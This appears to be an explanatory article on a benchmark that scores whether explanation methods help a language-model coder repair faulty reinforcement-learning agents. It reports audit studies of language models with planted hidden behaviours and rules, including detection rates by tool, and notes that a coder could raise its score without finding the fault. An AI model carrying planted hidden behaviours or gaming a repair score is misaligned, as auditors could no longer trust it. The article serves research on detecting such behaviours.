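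The coder might have made most of this repair just by reading the code, so Rachum and colleagues also give the same broken agent to a coder without any explanation method. If that coder reaches 52 points, the repair score is 32 / 80 = 0.4. The method gets credit only for the lift, the difference between the two repair scores, which is 0.1.

A further coder receives a plain description of the fault. If it reaches 84 points, its score is 0.8, so knowing the fault raises the score by 0.4 compared with working without help. The explanation method raised it by 0.1, a quarter of that gain. The remaining 0.2 would reflect the difficulty of the repair itself, which no diagnosis removes. This coder's score isn't a strict upper limit, since an explanation could contain details useful for the repair that a short description leaves out.

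Setting negative results to 0 gives a coder that makes the agent worse the same score as one that changes nothing. If the coder brings the agent down to 12 points, for example, the formula gives −0.1 but the reported score is 0. Rachum and colleagues plan to report the unadjusted value as well and to use it when they test whether explanations do harm.

The coder never has to state the cause, which avoids disputes over whether an answer is close enough to the truth. But this also lets a coder score well without finding the fault, by retraining the agent on more varied data. Subtracting the score of the coder working without explanations removes much of this effect on average. Rachum and colleagues plan to comment on whether the coder found the cause in each run, but not to include this in the score.

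The repair score reflects a fault only if the fault lowers performance under the test conditions. In normal games, Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agent scored 17.2 while it followed the opponent's paddle and 17.5 after the repair. With these values as P_broken and P_healthy, a random difference of 0.3 points would change the repair score by 1. To measure the repair, the researchers would have to hide the opponent's paddle during testing, and they can choose that test only because they already know the fault.

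They also predict that different methods will help with different faults, so no single ranking of methods will emerge. Unlike the separate user studies, the benchmark could test this by applying every method to the same faults. The planned faults include rewards of the wrong size, a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a traffic controller trained in quiet periods and then used at rush hour.

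### When an explanation makes a repair worse

Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to leave the coder worse off than without it for at least one fault. For example, the cooling agent with the faulty temperature sensor cools the data centre more than it needs to because the readings are too high. A reward decomposition would correctly show that the agent expects heavy penalties for overheating. The coder might conclude that the penalty is too large and reduce it. The agent would then use less energy, but the sensor would still be wrong, and the agent might cool too little in a real heatwave. Without the decomposition, the coder might have compared the sensor reading with the simulator's true temperature and found the fault.

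Two experiments on easier tasks, neither of which measured repair, have already found similar harm. Poor saliency maps made chess players worse at solving puzzles, and several people in the ASQ-IT study gave up a correct answer after watching more HIGHLIGHTS clips.

Rachum and colleagues will need more than their stated minimum of six runs for each combination of method and fault to confirm the prediction. Nine candidate faults and four methods would make 36 combinations, some of which will look harmful by chance, so they plan to correct for multiple tests. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, one of the tests they suggest, can't give a p-value below 1/64 (about 0.016) with six paired runs, even if the explanation does harm in all six. Under the correction, a single harmful combination would need a p-value of about 0.0014, which takes at least ten runs. They intend to set the final number after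 a pilot.

Audits of language models, in which an investigator tries to find a behaviour that researchers have planted, give some reason to take the prediction seriously. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an AI investigator tools for examining 56 such models. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%, partly because the target then reported faults it didn't have. On the hardest models, 9 of 12 tools made the investigator less successful. Some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator ignored or couldn't turn into the right hypothesis. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 models to follow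 hidden rules and tested whether another model could predict their decisions from ten examples. Methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each input improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when the models gave no explanation or a false one. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and when the models explained themselves truthfully, prompting them worked at least as well as any tool. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that such results depend strongly on how researchers trained the behaviour in, so they may not transfer even to other models with planted behaviours.

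### Would the results hold for people?

A language model is much cheaper to test than a group of programmers, and it can attempt the same repair many times without remembering the last attempt. Developers also increasingly leave debugging to such models, so Rachum and colleagues consider the results useful even if they don't apply to people. They propose using the benchmark to screen methods meant for human supervisors. They expect that a method that fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a person, though success with a model doesn't guarantee success with a person.

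The first half of that expectation is doubtful for visual explanations. In the Space Invaders study, people found the flawed agent by noticing that its ship never moved in the generated images. A person can see this at a glance, but a language model might miss it, especially if the method's software outputs the images as tables of numbers. Rejecting every method that failed with the coder could therefore discard some that work well for people.

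The coder may also need explanations less than a person does. One planned fault is the treasure-hunting agent's low discount factor, which is written in the training code. A language model trained on many similar programs could spot it quickly. If the coder repairs the agent fully without help, no explanation method can improve on that, and the result wouldn't show whether explanations help an operator who can't read the code. Rachum and colleagues plan to check how often the coder can name a fault from a description of the symptoms alone, before it has seen the agent, and to add unfamiliar combinations of faults.

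The wording of the instructions could also affect the scores. A clear guide with good examples may help the coder more than a better method with a poor guide, so each score reflects both the method and its package. One proposed test compares a long and a short package for the same method to see how far the scores differ. People might respond differently to the two, as the novices in Minecraft did when the short phrase helped them more than the full tree.

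Rachum and colleagues propose comparing the coder with people by interviewing about twelve readers who have programming experience. The readers would answer diagnostic questions like those of Gyevnar and Towers but would not attempt repairs, because a repair could fail due to poor programming rather than a poor explanation. Randomly assigning people to groups with and without the explanation would address differences in skill, but it would require far more than twelve people. An easier option would be to let people choose from a fixed list of repairs, such as changing a reward, replacing a sensor or adding winter data, and have a program carry out their choice. The repair score would then depend on their diagnosis and not on their programming, although the list would also give them a hint about the possible causes.
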